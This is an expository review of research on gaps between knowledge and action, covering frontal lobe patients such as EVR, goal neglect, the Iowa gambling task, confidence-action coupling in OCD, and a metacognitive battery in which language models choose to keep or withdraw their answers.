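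Patients with this kind of frontal lobe damage know the right plan. To be aware of their deficit, they would also have to know that they tend not to follow it, and the best-known cases provide much less evidence about whether they know this.

### A successful accountant

At 35, a careful and responsible accountant known as EVR had surgery for a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case in 1985.

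*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes EVR's life after he went back to work. He left his job to go into a building partnership with a former colleague who had been fired, and lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him, usually for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. Shaving and washing his hair could take a whole day. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

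His test results were good. Two years after the surgery he had a verbal IQ of 120 and a performance IQ, which depends less on language, of 108. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) instead gives his IQ as over 130. His memory score was 140 and his personality questionnaire results were normal. One evaluator concluded that his problems were emotional, not neurological, and that psychotherapy could treat them.

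EVR also gave good answers about other people's dilemmas. In one, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a patient after learning that the patient had resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR replied that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge whether he deserved treatment. Eslinger and Damasio thought EVR had learned normal social behaviour before his illness and could still recall it when asked, but that real situations "failed to evoke" it. Two young adults who suffered frontal damage before 16 months of age could not recall such knowledge, presumably because they had never acquired it.

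If EVR drew his answers from a store of old knowledge, as Eslinger and Damasio thought, those answers do not show that he could work out what to do in a new situation, such as a partnership offer from a dismissed colleague.

EVR therefore knew the right plan, at least for other people. Loring and Meador do not record what he thought of his own judgement. He later tried to persuade a socialite to back a business that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home, which suggests that he still trusted his judgement.

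### Breaking rules in the laboratory

The psychologist Brenda Milner tested patients in Montreal before and after surgeons removed part of their frontal lobes, usually to treat epilepsy. She used the card-sorting task, in which a patient may say that a pile is wrong and still put the card there. As Kolb (2022) explains in *Brenda Milner*, the patient sorts cards by colour, number or shape, and the examiner says only whether each choice is correct. After ten correct choices in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The test ends when the patient has completed six runs of ten or used all 128 cards.

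Patients who lost tissue from the dorsolateral frontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, completed an average of 3.3 runs before surgery and 1.4 after it. A comparison group with damage lower down, in the orbitofrontal and temporal cortex, averaged 5.3 before and 4.9 after. EVR's damage was also low in the frontal lobes, and he completed all six runs in 70 cards, when the minimum is 60. Given Milner's results, this score is expected and is poor evidence that his frontal lobes were working normally.

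These averages do not show whether the patients who failed could state the rule. Newstead and colleagues cite Milner's 1963 paper for the observation that patients can describe a logical course of action and then fail to carry it out. A patient who remarks on her error as she makes it still may not expect to repeat it on the next card or think of herself as impaired.

Milner also tested patients on a maze in which a loud click marked each wrong move and the rule was to go back one step after an error. Frontal patients broke the rules far more often than other patients did. Failing to notice their errors cannot be the whole reason, because a click followed each one.

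Card sorting and mazes present one thing to do at a time. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave three patients with head injuries several fairly simple tasks to fit into 15 to 30 minutes. One test involved errands in a shopping area, and the other, the six elements test, was done at a desk. In the version of the six elements test that *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes, people have two sets each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. They must attempt as many of the six as they can in a limited time while following a rule about switching between them.

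All three patients had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on one task. They scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on other tests of frontal function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation, and concluded that the patients formed intentions but could not bring them back to mind later unless something in the situation prompted them. Psychologists now call this pattern strategy application disorder.

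In a study in the proceedings of the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients with left frontal damage did badly on a modified six elements test because they broke its rules, not because they planned poorly. These results concern knowledge of the task. Neither they nor the findings on the three head-injured patients establish whether the patients knew they had trouble managing their time.

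### Goal neglect

In *The central executive component of working memory*, from the early 1990s, Baddeley and Duncan reported a way to produce a similar failure in healthy people. Pairs of letters or digits flashed up side by side on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds. An instruction at the start told people which side to watch, and they had to read out any letters on that side and ignore the digits. After the tenth of the thirteen pairs, a plus or minus sign appeared. A plus meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus meant the left.

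Of 90 adults, 15 ignored the plus or minus sign throughout the first 12 trials. All 15 explained the rule correctly before and after those trials, and pieces of paper marked PLUS and MINUS lay on the matching sides of the table. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named this goal neglect, meaning disregard of a task requirement that the person has understood and remembered.

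People rarely corrected this failure on their own. Someone who had neglected the sign for eight trials had only a 6% chance of starting to use it in the next four. After everyone had repeated the rule, and half had also begun answering questions about each trial, seven of the 15 started to follow it. In a further experiment with people in their sixties, the experimenter pointed out each error in the final trials, and by the end everyone was using the sign correctly, so they had been able to follow the rule all along.

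Baddeley and Duncan also tested seven patients with head injuries mainly to the frontal lobes. Five neglected the sign, compared with one in six of the healthy adults. This is a large difference, though from a small group of patients.

Healthy people with low scores on the Culture Fair test, which consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles, were also much more likely to neglect the sign. This result helps explain how frontal patients can have high IQs. The usual clinical test, the WAIS, averages many subtests, several of which depend on knowledge and skills acquired long ago. Baddeley and Duncan gave both tests to three frontal patients with severe problems in everyday behaviour. Their WAIS scores were 126, 128 and 130, but their Culture Fair scores were 87, 99 and 109. EVR's IQ scores came from the WAIS, so they do not rule out a similar loss.

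People who neglect the sign may not realize that they are breaking a rule they know. Duncan and colleagues write that it is as though the requirement "slips the subject's mind". If so, nothing prompts the person to notice the error until someone asks, and goal neglect is partly a failure of monitoring.

Baddeley and Duncan mention an older case in which monitoring seems to have been better. An examiner gave a patient scissors and string and asked him not to cut the string yet. The patient began cutting at once. When the examiner pointed this out, the patient agreed that he was not supposed to cut it and kept cutting. He knew the rule and had just heard that he was breaking it, so neither forgetting nor a failure to notice explains why he continued. The case is only an anecdote, and it does not show whether he could have predicted his own behaviour.

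### Knowing which decks are bad

EVR answered questions about imaginary people but made his mistakes with his own money, so his answers and his decisions are hard to compare. Damasio's group wanted a test in which knowledge and choice concerned the same thing. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave healthy people and patients with ventromedial damage a card game now called the Iowa gambling task.

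Players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card from the first two decks pays $100 in play money, but penalties average $1,250 for every ten cards, so a player who takes ten loses $250 overall. Cards from the other two decks pay only $50 each, but penalties average $250 for every ten, which leaves a profit of $250. Nobody tells the players this. The researchers stopped the game every so often to ask players what they knew, and recorded skin conductance, which rises slightly when a person has an emotional reaction.

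Healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could explain why. Their skin conductance also began to rise just before they took a card from a bad deck. Most could explain the game by about the 80th card. Several patients also worked out which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them, and their skin conductance did not rise beforehand. Bechara and colleagues concluded that knowledge may not be enough to produce good choices without an emotional signal, which Damasio calls a somatic marker.

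Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected to how the researchers had measured knowledge. The researchers had asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when answering such broad questions, especially things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

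Most students in the questionnaire group could identify a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. A deck counted as good if it was one of the two that had given that student the best results so far, because the $100 decks come out ahead early in the game. Students who chose well could nearly always justify their choice with figures, so it could be explained without an unconscious signal.

This objection is strong against the claim about healthy players but much weaker against the finding about patients. Maia and McClelland tested no patients and did not measure skin conductance. Broad questions are also more likely to lead researchers to underestimate what people know than to overestimate it. If the questions were too broad, the patients knew at least as much as Bechara and colleagues thought, and more of them may have known which decks were bad.

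The students, too, identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were exploring or enjoyed taking risks. A fair comparison therefore matches a patient who can name the bad decks with a healthy player who knows as much about them.

The patients could know that a deck was losing them money without knowing that they were unusually likely to go back to it.

### From knowledge to action

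The missing emotional signal is one of several explanations for the gap. On this account, a patient can work out that a deck is bad but feels no alarm as she reaches for it. It might also explain why EVR took hours to choose a restaurant, if no option felt better than the others. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) accept that emotions can also mislead, and that patients without normal emotional reactions do better than healthy people on some tasks.

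A rival explanation is that the patients are slow to unlearn. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out that the large losses in one of the bad decks come late, so players must give up a deck that seemed good at first. But Bechara and colleagues report that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, then return to it sooner and more often, as if the latest result counted for more than all the earlier ones. Many patients with this kind of damage also do very well at card sorting, which requires them to drop a rule that used to work.

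The patients seem to give too little weight to later consequences, whether good or bad, rather than simply finding large rewards irresistible. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a version of the game in which the penalties were immediate and the rewards came later. Healthy players learned to prefer the profitable decks, while the patients still favoured the losing ones.

Emotion has no obvious role in goal neglect, since people lose nothing by ignoring a plus sign. Baddeley and Duncan suggest instead that many possible goals compete to control behaviour, and that frontal damage makes it harder to select the right one. A person may then fail to act on an instruction they remember. In one of their experiments, people also had to press a key when a dot appeared. They missed about twice as many dots when the dot instructions came last, after a long explanation of the letters,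 as when they came first. If goals compete in this way, a reminder should restore the behaviour, as it did for many of the people who had ignored the sign.

It does not fit the man with the scissors, who carried on after a reminder. Capture by a cue or a habit is more plausible in his case, because the scissors and string could have prompted a familiar action that the instruction was too weak to stop. The neurologist François Lhermitte described two patients with frontal tumours whose surroundings seemed to determine what they did. In a room with a buffet, one patient, an engineer, helped himself to food. The other, a woman who had worked as a domestic servant, set out the glasses and offered to serve. Both believed they were acting of their own accord, so they were apparently unaware of the deficit.

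A rule that no longer applies can also take over behaviour. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) describes a man with frontotemporal dementia who spent a minute listing words that began with "p" and was then asked for animals. He named four animals, then an animal that began with "p", and after that gave only "p" words that were not animals. A healthy volunteer of the same age made a similar slip.

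Roca and colleagues later tested 101 healthy people, who had to repeat lists under one rule and then under another. Occasionally a list had the same correct answer under both rules, such as 2-8-8-2, which is the same forwards and backwards. People made more errors on the list after one of these, although they did not necessarily go back to the old rule. The overlap seems to disrupt performance more generally.

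Each of these explanations may be true of some patients, and nobody has shown that a single mechanism accounts for all the cases. The most recent attempt to unify them, *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown* (Zhang, 2026), proposes a measurable cost of turning knowledge into action and extends the idea to compulsive behaviour, but reports no data.

An interview can hide any of these problems because the examiner decides what to do first, presents one question at a time, and keeps the patient on the subject. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the examiner does part of the patient's control for her. At home, she has to remember without prompting to stop one job and start another, which Shallice and Burgess's patients failed to do.

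### How much evidence there is

Newstead and colleagues searched for the research behind the frontal lobe paradox after British clinicians told them the paradox was less familiar than some articles implied. Their searches returned 20,537 results, of which 28 were relevant. The total was large partly because the search included broad terms such as "frontal lobe syndrome", so the small share of relevant results is less of a problem than the content of the 28 documents.

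Twenty-two of the 28 texts were academic, and half of those were more than 30 years old. Only ten of the 28 used the name "frontal lobe paradox" or a close equivalent, and six of those ten were news articles or a briefing for the House of Commons. None of the seven case studies used the name. Four of the nine journal articles published since 2000 were position papers, which argue for a view without presenting new data.

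Position papers also cited one another. A 2018 article by Melanie George and Sam Gilbert cited a position paper by Priestley and Manchester, which cited an earlier one that Priestley and Manchester had written with a colleague. Most of the news coverage traced back to George and Gilbert's article, which was also the only source that the parliamentary briefing cited. A reader could easily mistake these sources for several independent confirmations.

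The review probably understates the evidence, though. One person did most of the screening, and the search terms did not include "goal neglect" or the gambling task. Neither Duncan and colleagues' 1996 paper nor the 1997 gambling study is among the 28. Both compared patients with healthy people better than the classic case studies could. Roca and colleagues note that other researchers have since found goal neglect repeatedly in children, older adults and several groups of patients, using different tasks.

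The evidence therefore suggests that some people with frontal damage can state a rule or identify a bad option and still act against it, but it does not show how common this is or that it is a single disorder. Frontal damage does not always cause it. A man known as K.M. lost about a third of both frontal lobes in an operation for epilepsy that had followed a head injury. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, his violent behaviour stopped, and he later served in the army. Removing tissue that was already damaged and causing seizures may have done him more good than harm.

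### Judging mental capacity

The dispute matters in Britain because of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which professionals assess whether a person can make a particular decision for herself. George and Gilbert warn that a patient with frontal damage may talk so well about her needs that an assessor thinks she can manage alone. She may also underestimate how much support she needs and so not ask for it. EVR's evaluator made a related mistake when he took good test results as a sign that the problem was not neurological.

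To have capacity under the Act, a person must be able to understand and retain the relevant information and to use or weigh it in making the decision. An interview is a good test of understanding but a poor one of use, because a patient who can give the right answer when asked may not apply that knowledge unprompted.

Newstead and colleagues agree that standard tests miss some of these deficits, but they worry that opinion will replace research when officials change the law or the methods of assessment. There is also a risk of judging capable people incapable, since healthy people also ignore good advice and lose money in bad partnerships. A foolish choice, or a scan showing frontal damage, is not enough to prove that someone cannot decide for herself.

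A repeated mismatch between what a person says she will do and what she then does would be stronger evidence. Relatives may have seen this mismatch, but an office test cannot show it. An assessor could ask a patient how she would do a week's shopping on a fixed budget, then go to the shop with her. He would have to keep quiet while she shops, because a reminder might be all she needs to follow her own plan.

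## Obsessive-compulsive disorder: accurate confidence that does not guide action

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts, called obsessions, and feel driven to repeat actions such as washing their hands or checking a lock. Many know the washing or checking is excessive but still can't stop. Psychiatrists call such symptoms ego-dystonic, meaning they conflict with what the person believes and wants.

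These patients seem to know about their problem without acting on the knowledge, but a patient who calls her washing excessive usually does so in a clinic. When she is standing at the sink, she may be much less sure that her hands are clean. In 2017 a group based mainly in Cambridge, Oxford and London looked for the same gap between knowledge and action in a computer game unrelated to dirt or locks.

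### Catching particles

Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, tested 24 patients with OCD and 25 healthy volunteers of similar age, gender and verbal IQ. In each of 300 trials, participants turned a dial to place a "bucket" on the edge of a large circle, then rated from 1 to 100 how confident they were that it would catch the next particle. The particle flew out from the centre only after they had given this rating. A catch earned ten points and a miss lost ten, and participants could win up to £5.

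The particles land around one spot on the circle, with a standard deviation of 12 degrees. The bucket is 36 degrees wide, so a player who keeps it centered on that spot will catch about 87% of the particles. On each trial, the spot has a one-in-eight chance of jumping to a random new place. After each miss, the player has to judge whether she was unlucky or the spot has jumped. She should hardly move the bucket if she was unlucky, but should move it to where the last particle landed if the spot has jumped.

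Psychologists call this a predictive-inference task. They measure the player's reaction by her learning rate, which is how far she moves the bucket divided by how far its centre was from the last particle. Suppose the bucket is at 100 degrees and the particle lands at 120, an error of 20 degrees. Her learning rate is 6/20, or 0.3, if she moves the bucket to 106, and 1 if she moves it to 120.

Vaghi and colleagues compared the players with a Bayesian model, which uses probability theory to estimate where the spot is. Its learning rate is Ω + (1 − Ω)(1 − ν), where Ω is the probability that the spot has just jumped and ν is the model's confidence in its current estimate. If four particles have landed near 100 degrees since the last jump, ν is about 0.8, because the next particle from the same spot should make up one fifth of the average. For a particle at 120 degrees, Ω is about 0.04. The learning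 rate is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.23, so the model moves its estimate by less than 5 degrees. If the particle had landed at 190 degrees instead, Ω would be almost 1 and the estimate would move nearly the whole way.

### What the patients did and what they reported

The patients' learning rates averaged 0.52 and the controls' 0.31. At those rates, a patient would move about 10 degrees after an error of 20 degrees, and a control about 6. The patients moved further than the controls after small, medium and large errors alike, and a few always moved to where the last particle had landed. This is a poor strategy because the last particle and the next one both scatter around the true spot. A player who uses it catches only about 71% of the particles while the spot stays put.

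The patients' confidence, however, fell after a jump and recovered over the next few trials just as the controls' did. Vaghi and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in how strongly confidence depended on recent errors, the model's probability of a jump and the model's confidence.

They then measured coupling directly by testing how well the change in a player's confidence from one trial to the next predicted how far she moved the bucket. The coefficient averaged 0.12 in controls and 0.05 in patients. It was lower in patients with more severe symptoms (r = −0.43), although with 24 patients the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.03 and −0.71.

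This is much better evidence than an interview. The patient places the bucket for a particle and then rates her confidence about that particle, so her knowledge and her action concern the same thing at nearly the same moment. The model also provides a standard for judging both. Without one, we could not tell whether patients moved the bucket too much or controls moved it too little, or whether a drop in confidence was justified.

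Still, the patients' confidence was accurate only in a limited sense. Vaghi and colleagues standardised each person's ratings, so their analysis could show whether confidence rose and fell at the right times, but not whether patients were more or less confident overall than controls. The model accounted for only about 11% of the variation in a typical patient's confidence and 15% in a typical control's, compared with more than 80% for their actions. Finding no difference between two small groups on such a noisy measure does not establish that the groups were the same.

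Another problem is that the players rated their chance of catching the particle, which depends on where they had put the bucket. A patient who has just chased a stray particle ought to be less confident than a control who has stayed near the right spot. If her confidence reflects only how settled the particles have been, she is monitoring the game better than she is monitoring herself. Vaghi and colleagues accept that the patients' confidence did not track their actions. They suggest that beliefs about the world influence confidence and action by separate routes, so a person need not monitor her own actions to report sensible confidence.

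### The same task with other people

Seow and Gillan (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, gave an online version of the task to 437 people from the general population, who also filled in nine psychiatric questionnaires. Those who reported more OCD symptoms had weaker coupling, as Vaghi and colleagues would have predicted. But so did people with more symptoms of depression, alcohol addiction, eating disorders, impulsivity or schizotypy (unusual beliefs and experiences that resemble mild psychosis). Results for the other three questionnaires were similar but less clear.

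Many people who score high on one of these questionnaires also score high on others, so Seow and Gillan regrouped the answers into three broader dimensions. Only "compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought" was associated with weaker coupling. Coupling was about 18% weaker for each standard deviation increase in this dimension.

The coupling was weaker for almost the opposite reason to the one Vaghi and colleagues had found. Compulsive people moved the bucket normally, but they were too confident, and their confidence rose by about 7 points on the 100-point scale for each standard deviation of compulsivity. It also responded less to jumps, to uncertainty about the spot and to whether they had just caught a particle. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like a fault in monitoring, whereas Vaghi's patients seemed to have a fault in control.

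A low coupling coefficient shows that confidence and action are only weakly related, but not which of them has gone wrong. To find that out, one has to compare each with the model.

*Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues, 2022) again studied diagnosed patients, comparing 27 adolescents with OCD and 46 healthy controls aged 12 to 19. The adolescents with OCD also had higher learning rates than the controls (0.90 against 0.61). The difference arose after small errors, when they often moved the bucket further than the error itself. Marzuki and colleagues speculate that a particle that only just landed in the bucket may have felt "not just right" to them.

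Coupling hardly differed, however, at 0.044 in the patients and 0.053 in the controls. It was about as weak in the healthy adolescents as it had been in the adult patients. Marzuki and colleagues suggest that healthy people may only learn to use their confidence as they grow up, which would hide a deficit in adolescents with OCD. Alternatively, the deficit may develop over years of illness. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the result.

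Low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, is not a full explanation either. Marzuki and colleagues calculated that they needed only about six participants, because some of the group differences in adults had been so large. For coupling, the published averages and standard errors imply an adult difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, and about 20 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Their study had enough people for that, but it could easily have missed a difference half the size. The smaller difference may be more realistic, because first reports from small samples often exaggerate an effect.

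The coupling measure is also somewhat unstable. Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024), in *Consistency within change*, had 219 members of the British public play the game twice, about three months apart. Coupling was fairly consistent within a session, but its reliability between sessions was only 0.43, where 1 would mean that people's scores agreed perfectly. Learning rates were more reliable, at about 0.67 when the spot had been stable. Reliability as low as 0.43 weakens any correlation with symptoms, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2.

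Loosen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.004 between OCD symptoms and coupling. Unreliable measures alone would not bring a correlation that close to zero unless the true relationship was weak. Symptoms were not related to confidence or learning rates either. The British participants played during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, but leaving out questionnaire items that the pandemic might have affected did not change the result. Loosen and colleagues used a standard OCD questionnaire and did not calculate the broader compulsivity dimension, so they did not repeat Seow and Gillan's main test, only the simpler test of OCD symptoms. Seow and Gillan had found that those symptoms were also related to coupling.

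*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers debate whether these results replicate and what causes them. So far, the finding that patients overreact to the latest particle has held up better than the finding that their confidence does not guide their actions. Adults and adolescents with OCD both overreacted, but only the adults showed a weaker link between confidence and action than their controls.

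### Setting reminders

A person who doubts her memory can compensate by setting reminders. Researchers have trouble deciding how many are enough, since someone with an excellent memory may need none.

Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, worked out the right amount of reminder setting for each person. Their 600 online participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a square in order. A few circles briefly flashed a colour when they appeared, and participants had to remember to drag these to the matching side when their turn came. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each of these circles, or set reminders by placing the circles near the correct side in advance and earn between 2 and 9 points for each, depending on the trial.

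Someone who gets 60% of circles right from memory, at 10 points each, earns an average of 6 points per circle. If she gets 100% right with reminders, she should use them whenever a correct circle with reminders is worth more than 6 points and rely on memory whenever it is worth less. In general, the break-even value is 10 times her accuracy from memory divided by her accuracy with reminders. Boldt and colleagues compared this value with the one at which each person actually switched. If she switches to reminders at 5 points when her break-even value is 6, she is using them too much.

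On average, people switched about half a point too early. People who were overconfident in their memory used fewer reminders, although the correlation was modest (−0.2). Compulsive people also set fewer reminders, although Boldt and colleagues had predicted that they would set more than they needed, as a kind of advance checking. Their overconfidence accounted for only about a fifth of this effect. The rest may come from perfectionism or a wish to manage without help, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

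Boldt and colleagues also expected compulsive people to rely less on their confidence when deciding whether to use reminders, but found no evidence of this (p = 0.86). Overconfidence was associated with fewer reminders to the same degree in people with high and low compulsivity. This suggests that compulsive people compensate too little partly because they misjudge their memory, and that they act on this misjudgement as other people do.

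This conflicts with the bucket results less directly than it seems to, because participants rated their confidence only once, before they had heard about reminders. The study can show that overconfident people set fewer reminders than underconfident people, but not whether one person's choices follow her own doubts from trial to trial. Someone could have ordinary confidence overall and still ignore it on every trial. The bucket task also requires players to keep learning, whereas the reminder task mainly requires them to judge how good their memory is. Boldt and colleagues add that they chose their sample size to detect overconfidence, and that detecting a weakened link between confidence and choice would have taken far more people.

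### Patients and people who score like patients

The two online studies that found overconfidence were measuring compulsivity in the general population. Their results apply to OCD only if people who report many symptoms on a questionnaire resemble patients with a diagnosis.

In *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals*, Hoven, Rouault and colleagues (2023) compared 40 patients who were taking no psychiatric medication with 40 healthy controls and 40 people from the general population whose OCD symptom scores matched the patients'. Everyone judged which of two boxes contained more dots and, on half the trials, rated their confidence.

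The controls were overconfident. The patients were just as accurate but less confident, so their average confidence was about right. The high scorers were as confident as the patients but made more mistakes, so they were overconfident. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the patients' did, while the patients were no worse at this than the controls.

After Hoven and colleagues adjusted for anxiety and depression, the patients' confidence in individual answers was still about 8.5 points lower than the controls'. This does not fit well with Seow and Gillan's earlier suggestion that patients might really be overconfident too, with depression and anxiety lowering their confidence.

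A study using a different task found a similar pattern. In *The metacognitive paradox of OCD* (2025), Loosen, Zaboski and colleagues asked 29 patients and 29 controls to work out which feature of some cartoon creatures, such as a colour or shape, earned a reward. The rule changed without warning every 6 to 11 trials. The two groups were equally accurate, although the patients took longer. On the hardest level, the patients' confidence averaged 41 out of 100 and the controls' 58. Yet from trial to trial, the patients' confidence followed that of an ideal Bayesian observer more closely than the controls' did.

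These patients chose as well as the controls, so they apparently used the good information they had. They may have managed this because the feedback in this game was always reliable. Reacting strongly to the last result helps when every result is informative but hurts when many are noise, as in the bucket task. The patients may therefore have more trouble ignoring misleading evidence than acting on what they know. Boldt and colleagues mention another study, by Hoven and others, that also found no loss of coupling in patients learning in a changeable environment.

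Another possible explanation for compulsions is low confidence. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* covers 23 studies of confidence in patients with OCD, most of them about memory. Many found that patients trusted their memory less than healthy people did even when it was just as good, though others did not. If a patient checks the door because she doubts that she locked it, her action follows her confidence, and her control is working as it should. Checking may then increase her doubt, because patients' confidence in their memory declines as they repeat a check. She could know that she generally checks too much and still be unsure each time whether she locked the door.

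The two explanations predict different things about reminders. If patients act on their doubts, they should set more reminders than other people with equally good memories, which the compulsive people in the online study did not do. Boldt and colleagues think patients might do this. They point out that reminders could help patients whose memory really is poor, but could also give them more things to check.

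## Keep or withdraw: testing whether models act on doubt about an answer

Koriat and Goldsmith had their students first answer every question and then decide which answers to volunteer. Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of test because they can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the test for 20 models from six companies.

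### The battery and the withdraw delta

Of the battery's 524 questions, 452 offer two possible answers and cover learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention and executive function. One asks which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. Another describes objects with invented names and asks which of two new objects probably shares a name with an earlier one. After each answer, the model chooses whether to KEEP or WITHDRAW it, and whether to BET that it is right. The other 72 questions test whether a model asks for help before it answers.

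The main measure, the withdraw delta, is the percentage of a model's wrong answers that it withdraws minus the percentage of its right answers that it withdraws. If the delta is zero, withdrawals are unrelated to whether the answers are right. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a corrected analysis of the same responses from November, gives error counts and withdrawal rates for the 452 two-choice questions. The numbers of withdrawn answers can be calculated from these.

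| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Withdraw delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 47 | 78 of 405 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 32 | 14 of 420 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 22 | 1 of 430 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 30 | 0 of 422 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 17 of 428 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 6 | 422 of 446 | 5 |

The delta compares a model's decisions with the truth, not with its confidence, so it does not measure coupling. The delta will be near zero if the model's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, however closely its decisions follow that confidence. It will also be near zero if the confidence does distinguish them but the decisions do not depend on it.

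### Three profiles

In April, Cacioli sorted the models into three profiles. Five models showed "blanket confidence", keeping at least 95% of their answers. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and Qwen 80B Think, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that reasons at length before answering. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed "blanket withdrawal", taking back nearly all of its answers even though it got nearly every question right.

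Eight models showed "selective sensitivity", meaning that their delta averaged at least 15 points across the five groups of questions. Sonnet had the highest average, at 39, followed by Haiku at 32. GPT-5.4 also qualified, with 28, while GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, averaged 14.6 and just missed the cut-off.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how selectively it withdraws, because accuracy and delta are close to independent, with a correlation of 0.16. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, which fits Haiku (13th for accuracy, second for delta) but not the models overall. Size is also an unreliable guide. As models got larger, the delta on the metacognition questions fell from 30 to 11 points in the Qwen family, rose from 17 to 28 in the GPT-5.4 family and stayed at about 18 in Google's Gemma family.

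Some of these figures rest on very few errors. Sonnet's delta on the executive-function questions was 93 points, the highest of its five. It answered 97.7% of those 88 questions correctly, so it made two errors and must have withdrawn both. Averaging the five groups gives those two errors as much weight as all of Sonnet's errors in any other group. Sonnet ranks first by that average but fifth when the 452 questions are pooled, as in the table.

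Cacioli also points out that each model answered each question only once, so nobody knows how much a profile would change on a second run. Moving the cut-offs by five points changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

Cacioli also worries that the choice between KEEP and WITHDRAW may reflect response style, a general tendency to prefer one option, as much as monitoring. The clearest example is R1, which withdrew 428 answers but bet that 171 of them were right. This is hard to explain if withdrawing an answer expresses doubt about it.

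*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion paper from April, wrongly described R1's monitoring as inverted, as if it withdrew right answers and kept wrong ones. R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 help-seeking questions, but the testing program recorded these refusals by default as answers that R1 kept and bet on, and then marked them wrong. Cacioli corrected the error in November but warns that similar defaults could be hidden in the results for the other 452 questions, because the published data do not include the models' responses to them.

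### Why a model might keep every answer

Cacioli calls blanket confidence "consistent with monitoring without control". On this reading, the model has information that some of its answers are probably wrong but does not use it. However, the battery does not measure that information separately from the decision to keep or withdraw an answer. The published example from the metacognition group asks for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, but the profiles do not use these ratings. A model with no information about which of its answers were wrong would also keep them all, so the result is equally consistent with a lack of monitoring.

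It fits better for some questions. Six of the learning questions are deliberately misleading, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong but kept and bet on every answer. These models showed no sign of doubting their answers, like the students who were sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Keeping every answer may also be sensible. The published example questions attach no points to KEEP or WITHDRAW, so a model has to guess how its choice will be scored. If it assumes that a kept answer gains as much when right as it loses when wrong, it should keep any answer that is more likely right than wrong. These questions have only two options, so the one the model rates as more likely has at least an even chance of being right by its own estimate. The model therefore has a reason to withdraw that answer only if it assumes that wrong answers lose more points than right answers gain.

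The counts suggest that the five models with blanket confidence differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro withdrew seven answers between them, and six of the seven were wrong, although only about 6% of all their answers were. This looks like decent monitoring combined with a very low criterion for keeping an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro withdrew 18 answers and only one was wrong, about what random selection would produce.

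The evidence is limited even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because each of the five models made only 22 to 30 errors. In the November analysis, Cacioli calculates that a model would have to make at least 35 errors, and keep all of them, before a test could establish that it almost always keeps its errors. Very accurate models are hard to study this way because only the questions they get wrong show how they treat their errors.

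*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) offers a possible substitute for the missing measure of monitoring. In that study, 33 models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings separated right from wrong answers fairly well for Gemini 3.1 Pro (AUROC 0.765), Qwen 80B Think (0.745) and R1 (0.769). Because these scores were measured outside the battery, they don't establish that the three models knew which of their answers in the battery were doubtful and failed to act on it.

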